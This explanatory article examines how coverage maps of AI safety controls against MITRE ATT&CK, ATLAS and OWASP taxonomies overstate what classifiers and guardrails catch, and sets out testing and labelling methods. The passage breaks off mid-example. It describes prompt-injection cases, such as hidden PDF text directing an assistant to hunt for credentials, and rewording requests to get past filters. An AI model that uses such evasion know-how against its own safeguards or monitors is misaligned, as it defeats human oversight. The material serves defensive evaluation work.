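# How coverage maps overstate what AI safety controls catch, and how to check them

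## What a coverage map is and why it can mislead

A coverage map is a table that matches an organisation's AI safety controls, tests or findings to a list of risks and marks which risks the organisation has covered. The list is called a taxonomy, and each entry is called a category. A control is anything meant to prevent or detect a harm, such as a filter on what users type or a model's trained refusals.

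In an invented example, a company puts a filter in front of its customer-service chatbot, and one category on its coverage map is help with fraud. The team tests the filter on a file of 20 stock prompts for that category. It blocks all 20, so the team marks fraud as covered. A month later, a colleague makes the same 20 requests in other words, and 12 get through. The filter has not broken. The mark showed only that the filter blocked 20 particular texts, but people who read the map took it to mean that the filter stops requests for help with fraud. The colleague changed the surface form of the requests, which is their wording, format or template, as distinct from their meaning or purpose.

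### What goes into the cells

Teams usually map classifiers, evaluations and red-team findings. A classifier is a model that reads an input or output and returns a verdict, such as harmful or harmless. A guardrail is a separate model or filter that can block text based on such a verdict. An evaluation is a set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the responses. A red-team finding is a report from testers who acted as attackers and got the system to do something it should not do.

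These are different kinds of evidence, and a single mark doesn't show which kind is behind it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an account of the safety work on the company's model GPT-6 Astra, describes several layers of control: refusals trained into the model, separate safety classifiers, and detection that runs offline. The content tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, run on the model without the separate safeguards. A good score on them is evidence about the trained refusals but not about the classifiers, although a map could put both in the same cell. A red-team finding records a failure, so if a team closes the route that the testers found and then ticks the cell, the tick means only that one known route is closed.

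A small map, again invented, might look like this:

| Category | Classifier | Evaluation | Red-team findings | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | Input filter | 20 stock prompts, all blocked | None | Covered |
| Self-harm | Input and output filters | 400 conversations, 372 handled safely | Two, both fixed | Covered |
| Prompt injection | None | None | One, fixed | Covered |
| Data leakage | None | None | None | Not covered |

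(Prompt injection means slipping instructions to a model, often inside a document or web page it reads, to override what its developer or user asked for.) A reader who sees only the last column cannot tell the top three rows apart.

### The taxonomies

Coverage mapping comes from conventional computer security, particularly from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE released it in 2015 with 96 techniques. By October 2026, the part on enterprise networks alone had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Separate parts cover mobile devices and industrial control systems.

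The words tactic, technique and procedure have fixed meanings here, which *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains using the example of password theft. The tactic is the attacker's reason for acting, in this case to get credentials. The technique is the means, in this case copying credentials that an operating system stores. Sub-techniques specify where the credentials are stored, such as in the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. The procedure is what a particular attacker did, such as the hacking group APT28's use of the scripting tool PowerShell to get into LSASS and read its memory.

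A coverage map normally has a cell for each technique, but in practice a control faces procedures. Strom and colleagues point out that defenders often cannot know all the procedures in advance, and they ask anyone who maps to ATT&CK to be able to explain which ones they cover. This advice matters even more for language models, where a new procedure may be just a new paragraph of text that an attacker can write with very little effort.

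ATT&CK was developed for networks and machines, and attacks on an AI model itself, such as corrupting its training data, did not fit it well. MITRE therefore built a second catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), modelled on ATT&CK and intended to complement it. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, among them Reconnaissance, Persistence and Exfiltration. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* lists roughly 101 techniques under the tactics in the May release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. Each technique has a maturity label. Extracting a model's hidden instructions is labelled Feasible, leaking data through a language model is labelled Demonstrated, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its own refusals,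 are labelled Realized. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter on these labels that helps users separate emerging threats from mature ones. The same post announced monthly releases, so a map needs to state which release it follows.

Guardrails can't catch some of the techniques in ATLAS. In one, an attacker reads published papers and technical blogs to learn what models a company uses, and a chatbot filter can't detect that. A map of input filters against ATLAS should therefore have gaps.

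The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a Top 10 for applications built on large language models. It ranks risks in an application, whereas ATLAS lists the steps an attacker takes. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving an AI system more permissions or autonomy than it needs). The other seven are supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as system prompts, weaknesses in the vectors and embeddings behind AI search and memory, and poor handling of a model's output. OWASP describes the edition as grounded in thousands of real incidents, but rank is not a count of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest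 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection has come first for three editions running, although recorded cases remain relatively few.

AI laboratories mostly report results using categories they define themselves. Harm categories cover what a model should refuse to produce, and capability categories cover what it is able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists eight harm categories in its main table: violent illicit behaviour, nonviolent illicit behaviour, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors. Each category's score is the share of test responses that did not break OpenAI's policy, ranging from 0.703 for gore to 0.957 for nonviolent illicit behaviour. OpenAI also tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Anthropic uses different categories. Its *System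 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 assesses chemical and biological risks, autonomy and cyber capabilities, and has separate tests for child safety, mental health and election integrity, which is not among the eight categories in OpenAI's main table.

A company that switches from one list to another could therefore see gaps appear or disappear on its map, even if its controls stay the same. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP Top 10 and found that the two aligned substantially but unevenly. Some OWASP categories hardly appeared in the ATLAS cases, and some weaknesses were specific to one kind of data, such as text or images. The OWASP list also left out much of what attackers do to prepare.

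### Recall, false positives and attack success

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a control catches. The fraud filter caught all 20 stock prompts, a recall of 100%, and 8 of the 20 reworded ones, a recall of 40%. Across both sets, it caught 28 of 40, a recall of 70%. Each figure is correct only for the prompts it was measured on, so a recall figure means little without a description of the test set.

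The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a control wrongly flags. If the same filter stops 30 of 1,000 ordinary customer questions, its false-positive rate is 3%. Recall can mislead without this rate, since a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. Laboratories openly accept some false positives in order to catch more harmful inputs. Anthropic, for example, chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1 and accepted that they would keep blocking some benign uses.

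Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack achieves its goal. OpenAI reports that in one set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every request a model did not refuse counts as a successful attack, the attack success rates are 8.5% and 41% of attempts. Counting by scenario can give a very different figure. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of ten scenarios and succeed five times, each time in a different scenario. They have succeeded in 5% of attempts and 50% of scenarios.

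### Four sources of overstatement

A label on a coverage map may be broader than the control it is matched to. ATLAS's entry for jailbreaks includes prompts written to get round a model's refusals, but it also includes altering the weights of a model that the attacker holds, or removing its guardrails. An input filter can address only the prompts, yet a tick beside "LLM Jailbreak" suggests that it covers the whole entry. Laboratories' own category names can cause the same problem. In 2026, OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" without changing the test, which concerns graphic content and had never covered violent roleplay or help with violent acts. A reader of the older tables could easily have thought that it did.

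The tests behind a mark may be few, or so alike that a large number of them adds little. Data leakage in ATLAS can draw on a model's training data, on documents connected to the model, or on other users' information, and a thousand tests of the training data leave the other two routes untested. OpenAI had a similar problem with its standard set of disallowed requests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that recent models performed "close to perfectly" on that set, and that OpenAI judged it no longer gave a useful signal. The company built a harder set of long, many-turn conversations resembling real use, and the scores for GPT-5.5 Instant quoted above come from tests of this harder kind. Those scores don't estimate how often the model fails in everyday use, because OpenAI deliberately chose cases that its existing models handled badly. But a map based on the old set would have had a tick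 in every row, even though OpenAI could readily find conversations that its models got wrong.

A control may also recognise only the forms of an attack it was built or tested on, as the fraud filter did. Conventional security has the same problem. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) gives the example of an attacker creating a scheduled task on Windows. The attacker can use PowerShell, a command-line program or a registry edit, and each route gives defenders something different to detect. A rule written for only one route still gets the technique's tag. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to guard against this problem by taking half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data.

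The headline figure can also mislead, because it tends to count categories covered rather than harmful inputs caught. The invented map above marks three of its four categories as covered, or 75%. Suppose 1,000 harmful inputs arrive in a month, 600 of them are attempts at data leakage, and the controls catch 70% of the remaining 400. The organisation has stopped 280 of the 1,000, or 28%. Even within a single cell, two organisations can show the same technique as green "while having dramatically different capabilities behind that box", in Feffer's words. MITRE has begun to publish finer measures for that reason.

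### What maps are good for

The maps are still useful. A taxonomy gives people a common set of names, so that a red team, a vendor and an auditor can all mean the same thing by "prompt injection". OWASP has mapped its ten risks onto nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, so a team can carry findings from one list to another, though with the losses that Ogbanufe and Agrawal describe.

Coverage maps are also useful for finding gaps, and they are more reliable about what is missing than about what is present. A tick can rest on almost any evidence, but an empty row means that nobody has a control or a test there, provided the team filled in the table honestly. Strom and colleagues list finding gaps among the main uses of ATT&CK, but warn that the catalogue is not a checklist and that covering all of it is unrealistic.

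The third use is planning. A red team can take a technique from the matrix, work out which ways of carrying it out would matter for the system being tested, and test those. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS*, a security vendor's guide, recommends mapping the AI system from end to end before choosing techniques, and recording an owner for each risk, because work on a risk tends to stall when nobody owns it. A planner who sees a marked cell can ask which tests the team ran, and the answer helps decide what to try next.

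## Deciding what "covered" means

The invented map gave fraud, self-harm and prompt injection the same mark, although the evidence behind the three rows differed greatly. Whoever draws up a map has to decide which conditions a control must meet before a category counts as covered. Conventional security has no settled definition to copy. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE centre that does research with member companies, listed the meaning of "coverage" of an ATT&CK technique among its questions for 2026, eleven years after MITRE released the ATT&CK catalogue.

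### A ladder of claims

A mark can stand for any of five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest. An implementation is one behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique. An adaptive attacker is a tester who changes the attack in response to what the control does.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | Someone assigned the control to the category | The team means the control to address this category |
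| Tested once | A record of one harmful input and the control's response | The control was running and caught that input |
| Catches the known implementations | A list of implementations, with test results for each | The control catches the listed ways, in roughly the wordings tested |
| Catches unseen variants | Results on kinds of input that the developers kept out of building and tuning | The control probably catches new variants about as different as those in the test |
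| Holds against an adaptive attacker | Results from testers who adapted, with their budget | An attacker of similar skill and budget would probably fail |

Many maps are based only on which techniques the detection rules are labelled with. According to its product documentation, TeskaLabs (2026), which sells security monitoring, colours a technique green if any detection rule maps to it, and a darker green if more rules do. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) likewise counted the rules for each technique in four public collections. Neither method shows whether the rules work, and many don't. According to a vendor's figures for 2025, reported in Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, an average of 13% of the rules in companies' monitoring systems can never fire, for reasons such as a misconfigured data source. Markovic's *Threat detection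 dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports that 47% of 14,652 detections examined needed fixing.

A single successful test proves that a control works in at least one case. The 20 stock fraud prompts prove little more than that for the fraud row, because they were so alike. In the prompt injection row, the team fixed the one finding, but that shows the control works only if someone repeated the attack after the fix.

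The team also has to decide what "catches" means. NetSPI, a security testing firm, distinguishes between logging an event, detecting it, alerting a person and responding, and treats prevention as something that can happen with or without the others. AI controls differ in the same way. A guardrail can block a dangerous response before the user sees it. The offline detection that OpenAI describes is also useful, but it can find misuse only after the user has received the response.

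A stronger claim doesn't necessarily include the weaker ones. Skilled testers might spend a week failing to get past a control by one route while nobody tries the others. The result of an adaptive test also means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts, the hours spent, and what the testers knew about the control, because almost any control can withstand ten minutes of testing. Once developers use the results on unseen variants to improve the control, those variants count as known. Each of the five claims also needs a false-positive rate beside it, just as recall does.

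### Why one test cannot establish coverage

After one test, the tester knows that the control reacted but not what it reacted to. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024), an article in the security firm's series on detecting attacks, gives an example with two attack tools and two detection rules. Both tools list the users with sessions on a Windows machine, which helps an intruder find where a valuable account is active. Get-NetSession is a PowerShell script, and get-netsession is a small compiled program that runs inside software the intruder has already planted. Both call the same Windows function, so their underlying behaviour is identical.

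One of the rules searches PowerShell's logs for the text "Get-NetSession". It catches the script but misses the compiled program, which never uses PowerShell. The other rule fires when any process calls NetrSessionEnum, a lower-level procedure that both tools use, so it catches both. Suppose a red team runs the script and the client reports an alert. Either rule could have produced it, and if it was the text search, the compiled program would have gone unnoticed. SpecterOps therefore describes the first test as "as good as meaningless" for judging coverage, which is fair except that the test can still expose rules that never fire at all.

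As a remedy, SpecterOps proposes triangulation, which means running further tests that differ from the first in a known way. If the same rule also catches the compiled program, it cannot depend on PowerShell. A tester can compare the results to work out whether a rule is mainly tool-based (it depends on details of one tool, such as a name), modality-based (it depends on the means of execution, such as PowerShell) or behaviour-based (it depends on the action itself). Many rules are mixtures, such as the text search, which depends on both a tool's name and PowerShell.

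SpecterOps assumes that every rule is tool-based until the tests prove otherwise. The assumption holds even when a client detects both tools, if a different rule caught each one, because each rule has caught only one tool. This standard is strict, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims coverage.

NetSPI similarly objects to vendors who announced 100% coverage after MITRE's product evaluations, because a product can catch one procedure for a technique and miss others. Ideally, a detection would look for what NetSPI calls a "base condition", a trace that appears however the attacker carries out the technique. NetSPI concedes that such a trace doesn't always exist, and that a company's logs may not record it. In those cases, testers have to try many procedures and combine the results into an estimate of coverage.

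### Summiting the Pyramid

In September 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense published a way to measure how many of those procedures a set of rules can detect, without testing every one. The method belongs to a project named after the Pyramid of Pain, which relates kinds of clues about an attack to how well an attacker can evade detections based on them (*Overview*). The current release, *Summiting the Pyramid* (2026), has two measures. Implementation coverage is the number of behaviourally distinct ways of performing a technique that a rule can observe. Detection quality concerns the signals the rule relies on.

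An implementation is narrower than a technique and broader than a procedure. The earlier example was a scheduled task, which is a job that Windows runs at a set time. Creating one through PowerShell, the command-line program or a registry edit counts as three separate implementations, and Feffer adds a fourth, a task definition in XML. Two attackers who both use the command-line program but name their tasks differently are using the same implementation.

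The researchers built a catalogue of implementations from ATT&CK's technique descriptions and procedure examples, along with tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small scripted attacks. They identified practical ways to carry out each technique and removed incidental details, such as a particular attacker's choice of tool. Each entry lists the steps and the system interactions they require, using the same vocabulary for all techniques. The sources were too large and varied to process by hand at a useful scale, so they used a language model to break the material down into structured entries.

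If the catalogue lists eight implementations of a technique and an organisation's rules can observe two of them, the implementation coverage is 2/8. A conventional map would show that technique in green, but the fraction shows that six implementations are missing, and the team can look them up in the catalogue. Attackers may heavily favour one implementation, so the two observed could account for most attacks or hardly any, and 2/8 doesn't mean that the rules would catch a quarter of attacks.

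The Center automated the count in a program, the Detection Coverage Calculator. It reads rules written in Sigma, a shared format for detection rules, and compares the log fields they use with the system interactions in the catalogue. The field-level mappings cover Windows Security events and Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records activity on a machine. Because the calculator analyses the text of the rules rather than running attacks, a rule can get credit for an implementation even if the company never switched on the logs the rule needs. The result estimates what the rules could observe, so the team still has to run tests before it can claim its controls catch the known implementations.

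Detection quality consists of robustness and precision. Robustness is how difficult it is for an attacker to evade or manipulate a signal. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), the earlier version of the method, grades it on five levels:

| Level | What the signal depends on |
|---|---|
| 5 | The technique or sub-technique itself |
| 4 | Some of its implementations |
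| 3 | Tools already present, or activity inside the network boundary |
| 2 | Tools the attacker brings, or activity outside the boundary |
| 1 | Ephemeral values |

On this scale, a search for the text "Get-NetSession" would rank low, because the name belongs to a tool the attacker brings. A rule based on NetrSessionEnum would rank much higher.

Precision is how well a signal distinguishes malicious activity from harmless activity. A rule that fired on every new scheduled task would be hard to evade, but it would give its users far too many false alarms because administrators routinely create such tasks. Alerts from a rule that looked for one known malicious file name would be credible, but an attacker could evade it by changing the name.

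For some techniques, the usual data isn't enough to tell whether the activity is malicious. Cunningham (2026) calls these ambiguous techniques and recommends adding context, such as what happened before and after the event. Cunningham's method for choosing log sources scores robustness separately from coverage of implementations, so a source that captures many implementations but is easy to evade doesn't score well on both.

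The calculator takes its robustness and precision values from a "scoring dictionary", a list of standard scores for different log fields. This makes the scores consistent between organisations, but a standard precision score isn't a measured false-positive rate. The same kind of event may be rare in one company and constant in another.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's case study, *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, examines 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs and concludes that the rules' ATT&CK mappings alone do not reveal the depth or quality of their coverage. Because the rules all use one family of logs, the study can't establish how often labels overstate coverage in general. Its conclusion still matters beyond the Sigma collection, because commercial security vendors often draw on crowdsourced rules and there is no systematic understanding of how people develop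 or vet them (Virkud, Wang and Bates, 2026). A weak rule with a broad label can therefore end up in many companies' products.

### A worked example for an AI control

Suppose that a school uses a tutoring chatbot, which may explain a topic and comment on drafts but shouldn't write pupils' essays for them. The category on the map is "writing the essay". The control is a guardrail that reads each typed message separately, before the chatbot answers. An invented catalogue for this category might have six implementations:

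| How the pupil gets the essay written | What a control would have to examine |
|---|---|
| Asks for the essay outright | The typed message |
| Asks for a model answer to the set question | The typed message |
| Asks for one paragraph at a time | Several turns of the conversation |
| Pastes rough notes and asks for a polished version | The notes and the chatbot's response together |
| Writes an opening sentence and asks the chatbot to continue | The chatbot's response |
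| Attaches a photo of the worksheet and asks for help | The image and the chatbot's response |

Of these, the guardrail has enough information to recognise only the outright request and the request for a model answer. The team therefore knows before testing that its implementation coverage is at most 2/6. To find out whether it does catch those two, the team would have to try each in many wordings. A hundred rewordings of the outright request would test that implementation well, but would not change the coverage fraction.

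SpecterOps' triangulation works here too. If the guardrail blocks an outright request, the tester can send the same request without the word "essay". If that message gets through, the guardrail was probably reacting to the word. The tester should also note which control responded each time. If the guardrail stops one request and the chatbot's trained refusal stops another, the tester has no evidence that either control would have stopped both.

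The example also has a rough equivalent of a base condition, which is that the chatbot ends up producing finished essay text on the set question however the pupil goes about it. A second guardrail that read the chatbot's responses and tracked them across the conversation could in principle cover all six implementations. It should also be more robust, because a pupil can easily reword a request but still needs the essay.

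Precision would be harder to achieve. A teacher who wants a model answer to discuss in class might ask for it in exactly the words a pupil would use, and the response would be the same. This technique is ambiguous in Cunningham's sense, so the control would need context, such as whether the account belongs to a teacher or a pupil.

Real catalogues for AI systems will need source material. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has helped to develop the first scenarios for emulating attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, with code that lets testers choose which model to use. These scenarios could provide source material, as the Atomic Red Team tests did for the Windows catalogue, but they don't yet list the implementations of each ATLAS technique.

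### Where the method fits AI controls poorly

The biggest difficulty is that language has no natural finite list of implementations. Windows has a limited number of interfaces through which a program can create a scheduled task, and different tools often call the same procedure, as the two in SpecterOps' example did. A request to a language model can be any text the model understands, and the boundary between a new implementation and a new wording is a matter of judgement.

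The fraction therefore depends on who wrote the list. Another tester might split "asks for a model answer" into "asks for a model answer" and "asks for an example of top-grade work". If the guardrail recognised both, its coverage would rise from 2/6 (33%) to 3/7 (43%) with no change to the guardrail. A team could raise its figure by splitting the entries its guardrail does well on and merging the others. Testers can guard against this by settling the list before running the tests and publishing it with the result. Two organisations can compare their fractions only if they used the same list.

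The catalogue also contains only known implementations, which is a limitation for Windows as much as for chatbots. MITRE's researchers built theirs from existing records of techniques, procedures and tests. A score of 8/8 would mean that the rules can observe everything on the list, but it would be little evidence that they can observe a ninth method that an attacker invents later. To claim that a control catches unseen variants, a team needs a separate test with material that wasn't used to build the control.

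Finally, nobody can read a neural classifier's logic the way the calculator reads a Sigma rule. The rule names the fields and values that trigger it, but the classifier's behaviour depends on a very large number of learned weights. In the tutoring example, the guardrail could not have caught four of the implementations because it never received the necessary information. Only tests can show whether it catches the other two, and the result will usually be a rate rather than a yes or no, since the guardrail may catch some wordings and miss others. A team that wants to count an implementation as caught has to set a threshold, such as 95% of the wordings tested, and should set it before seeing the results.

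## Assigning controls and findings to categories

Before a team can test a control against a category, someone has to assign the control to it. This assignment supports only the weakest claim on the ladder, "labelled", but every later figure depends on it. If a team files a red-team finding under the wrong category, the map overstates the problems in that category and understates them in the correct one.

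### Who assigns the label, and from what evidence

In conventional security, people mostly assign controls and findings to categories by hand. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) describes matching detection rules to ATT&CK's about 670 techniques and sub-techniques as a complex, error-prone manual process. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 practitioners who write up attacks for other organisations, and 10 named matching behaviour to standard taxonomies as a challenge.

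ATLAS is a much smaller catalogue, but it isn't quick to use either. The developer of InferenceWall, an open-source firewall for applications built on language models, expected to map its 100 detection signatures to ATLAS in an afternoon but needed three days (Uzy, in *Your WAF thinks in ATT&CK. Your LLM app needs ATLAS*). The developer settled most doubtful cases by mapping what the signature detects and ignoring what the attacker intends. A signature that detects Base64-encoded text therefore goes under prompt obfuscation, even though the attacker is probably using the encoding to hide an injection.

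Expel, a company that monitors other firms' systems for attacks, follows the same rule. Crone (2026), in *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS*, tells analysts to label the behaviour a detection observed, not the intent they suspect. Otherwise, the Base64 signature could be labelled "prompt injection", and that row would look covered even though the signature misses every injection in plain text.

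Both accounts describe practice. Neither gives detection rates, so they can't show whether maps made this way are more accurate than others.

A neural classifier has no readable logic, so the team has to categorize it using the policy its developers trained it to apply, the kinds of examples in its training data, and its test results. These kinds of evidence differ a lot in strength, so the map should record which ones the label is based on. For a red-team finding, the evidence is the transcript, including both what the tester typed and what the system did afterward.

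### Controls that fit several categories, or none

One InferenceWall signature catches requests for the model to adopt a persona. Uzy labelled it as both jailbreak and direct prompt injection, and considers it correct for the signature to appear in both cells. However, this means the cells are no longer independent. The signature counts listed in the post add up to 113, although there are only 100 signatures, and an attacker who evades a double-labelled signature creates a gap in two rows.

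Expel allows only one primary technique per detection, but Crone's worked example has two. An employee uploads a vendor's PDF containing tiny white text with instructions for the AI assistant to search for credentials, and the assistant does so. Crone labels this as prompt injection followed by tool misuse. That seems fair, since the detection looked at both the planted text and the resulting tool call, but it shows that a one-label rule is hard to apply even to a worked example.

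A workable compromise is to give each control one primary label, which counts towards coverage, and as many secondary labels as analysts find useful for searching. A secondary label should count towards coverage only after the control has passed a separate test for that category.

Other controls do not clearly fit any category. Ten of InferenceWall's signatures catch rewordings of known attacks by measuring similarity in meaning, and the attacker may not be using any particular technique. Uzy filed them under "prompt crafting", admitted that this was a judgement call, and recommends writing down the reason for every such decision so that others can challenge it.

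Some categories cannot fit any control of a given kind. Expel marks 13 of the 16 ATLAS tactics as covered and calls the other three (Reconnaissance, Resource Development and AI Attack Staging) "structural zeros", because attackers do that work on their own machines, where Expel cannot see it. A map should mark these categories differently from gaps that the team could close.

### How three security products labelled the same threats

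The most thorough evidence on labelling comes from conventional security. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines the rules of three commercial products that watch computers and logs for signs of intrusion. In October 2022 the researchers collected 867 rules from Carbon Black, 911 from Splunk and 473 from Elastic, all tagged with ATT&CK techniques. ATT&CK then had 191 techniques, and the researchers ignored sub-techniques.

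Carbon Black's tags covered 55% of the techniques, Splunk's 52% and Elastic's 48%. Sigma, the crowdsourced collection, reached 79% with 2,195 rules, but Virkud and colleagues reported it separately because its rules may not go through uniform quality control.

Many of the tags belonged to rules that the vendors themselves rated as less important. When the researchers removed the low- and medium-risk rules, coverage halved, to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black has severity scores instead of risk scores, and these describe the potential damage but not how likely the alert is to be right. When the researchers kept only its high-severity rules, coverage did not halve and was 46%.

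Coverage of tactics hardly changed when only high-risk rules were left. Splunk still had at least one rule in 13 of the 14 tactics, and Elastic in 12. A count of tactics, such as Expel's 13 of 16, can therefore stay high even when most of the techniques within those tactics have no rule.

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, or 27.7%. Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and agreed on likely reasons:

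| Likely reason for having no rule | Techniques |
|---|---|
| No effective detection method | 21 |
| The target is infrastructure other than the monitored computer | 13 |
| Detection depends on the client's own applications and services | 9 |
| The suggested detection method is too vague | 9 |
| The activity takes place on third parties' platforms | 8 |
| Detection requires tracing a chain of events | 4 |
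| The activity is in hardware or firmware | 3 |
| The activity involves removable media | 3 |
| The technique works on people | 1 |
| Unknown | 2 |

Some techniques had more than one reason, so the column adds up to more than 53. For 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row, MITRE itself concedes that the suggested detection is ineffective. A vendor could still write a rule for each of these and tag it as covering the technique, but the rules would give its customers false alarms. Virkud and colleagues conclude that trying to reach full coverage could make the rules worse.

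They then checked whether vendors used the same labels for the same threats. They found 37 threats, including malware, software vulnerabilities and hacking groups, that were named in rules from at least two products. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique label. The products' labels matched completely for one threat. Across all 37 threats, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

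This figure probably overstates the disagreement about labels, because two vendors may have written rules for different activities of the same hacking group. The near-identical rules are stronger evidence of disagreement. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule that fires when someone runs nslookup, a program for looking up internet addresses, with certain options. Splunk's version includes one extra option. Elastic tags its rule with a technique for controlling a compromised machine, while Splunk tags its rule with a technique for stealing data. An analyst could reach different conclusions about the same event depending on which product the company bought, though Virkud and colleagues consider both labels reasonable readings of ATT&CK's descriptions.

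Vendors also sometimes labeled their own rules inconsistently. Carbon Black had two rules for the NotPetya malware. Any event that triggered the narrower rule would also trigger the broader one, yet the broader one had an additional label for credential theft. Overall, 15.5% of the rules had more than one technique label. One Splunk rule had six, across five tactics.

When the researchers took these results to MITRE, one staff member replied that varied labelling might even be a good thing, because people should look at the detailed behaviour anyway. Virkud and colleagues accept this for experienced analysts who use labels to explain an alert. Varied labelling becomes a problem when people count the labels to measure coverage. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure".

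### What carries over to AI controls

ATLAS categories also overlap. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are at least as hard to separate as the two techniques in the nslookup example, and Uzy's double labels result from that. As with the low-priority rules, a classifier that only writes to a log, or that a team has tuned so cautiously that it seldom fires, has the same label on the map as one that blocks requests.

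The percentages don't apply to AI safety controls because they describe 2022 rules for conventional computers, and some of the reasons for missing rules, such as removable media, have little to do with a chatbot. More importantly, anyone can read a detection rule and dispute its tag, as the researchers did. A content classifier usually comes with its developer's own list of harms, which an outsider can check only by testing.

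A test in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows why a label based on tests of one kind of harm shouldn't be copied to another. Ray used Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, to judge what AI agents were about to do. On a curated set of 60 agent actions, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for an agent to find, it flagged 54% of the injections and wrongly blocked 10% of the ordinary tasks. The false-block rates are nearly the same, so a stricter setting in the first test can't explain the difference in detection rates.

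The test sets were small. AgentDojo supplied 35 injections, so 54% is about 19 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 38% to 70%. The curated set also included some prompt-injection cases, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate two harms. The classifier also saw the AgentDojo injections as bare instructions, without the documents that would have contained them. The same instruction to transfer money can be harmless when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a web page.

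Another of Ray's experiments isolates this last problem. In 123 pairs, the action and the instruction were the same, but the instruction came from the trusted user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with half a billion parameters gave both versions the same score in every pair. In cases like these, a control doesn't qualify for the label "prompt injection" unless it receives information about the instruction's source and can use it.

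These caveats leave the cause of the drop uncertain, but the label is still fairly easy to decide. A team that measured 85% and copied the mark to its prompt injection row would have greatly overestimated how well the control performs on AgentDojo.

Labels also change meaning when a team moves them from one taxonomy to another. Ogbanufe and Agrawal's comparison of 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP Top 10 used directed content analysis, which means starting from a fixed set of categories and coding each case against them. Their three kinds of gap call for different treatment:

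| Gap | What to do when labelling |
|---|---|
| Some OWASP categories hardly appear in the ATLAS cases | Look for findings elsewhere, because the ATLAS cases will leave these rows nearly empty |
| Some weaknesses are specific to one kind of data | State in the label whether the control reads text, images or audio |
| OWASP leaves out attackers' preparation | Keep these findings as "unmapped", and don't force them into the nearest OWASP risk |

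### A labelling procedure

The first step is to write an inclusion rule for each category, with an exclusion and a ruling on at least one borderline case. For the customer-service chatbot in the earlier example, the rule for prompt injection might read:

| Part of the rule | Text |
|---|---|
| Include | Instructions in content the model reads, or in a user's message, that try to override the developer's or user's instructions |
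| Exclude | A direct request for harmful content that makes no attempt to override anything |
| Borderline | If a planted instruction makes the chatbot issue a refund, the primary label is prompt injection and the secondary label is tool misuse |

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,521 attacks on language models into categories. Two of the categories, bypassing a model's safety training and hijacking its tools, overlapped, so they assigned an attack to the first if it succeeds through harmful output and to the second if it needs the model to take an action.

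Next, two people should label the same items without seeing each other's answers or a model's suggestions until they have recorded their own. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), a reviewer labeled each incident from its text alone, then saw the labels that three language models had chosen and made a final decision. Seeing the models' labels first could have led the reviewer to repeat their mistakes.

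The team then measures how well the labellers agree. The simple percentage is misleading, because two people who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. Suppose that two people each decide whether 100 red-team findings are prompt injection:

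| | Second labeller: yes | Second labeller: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First labeller: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

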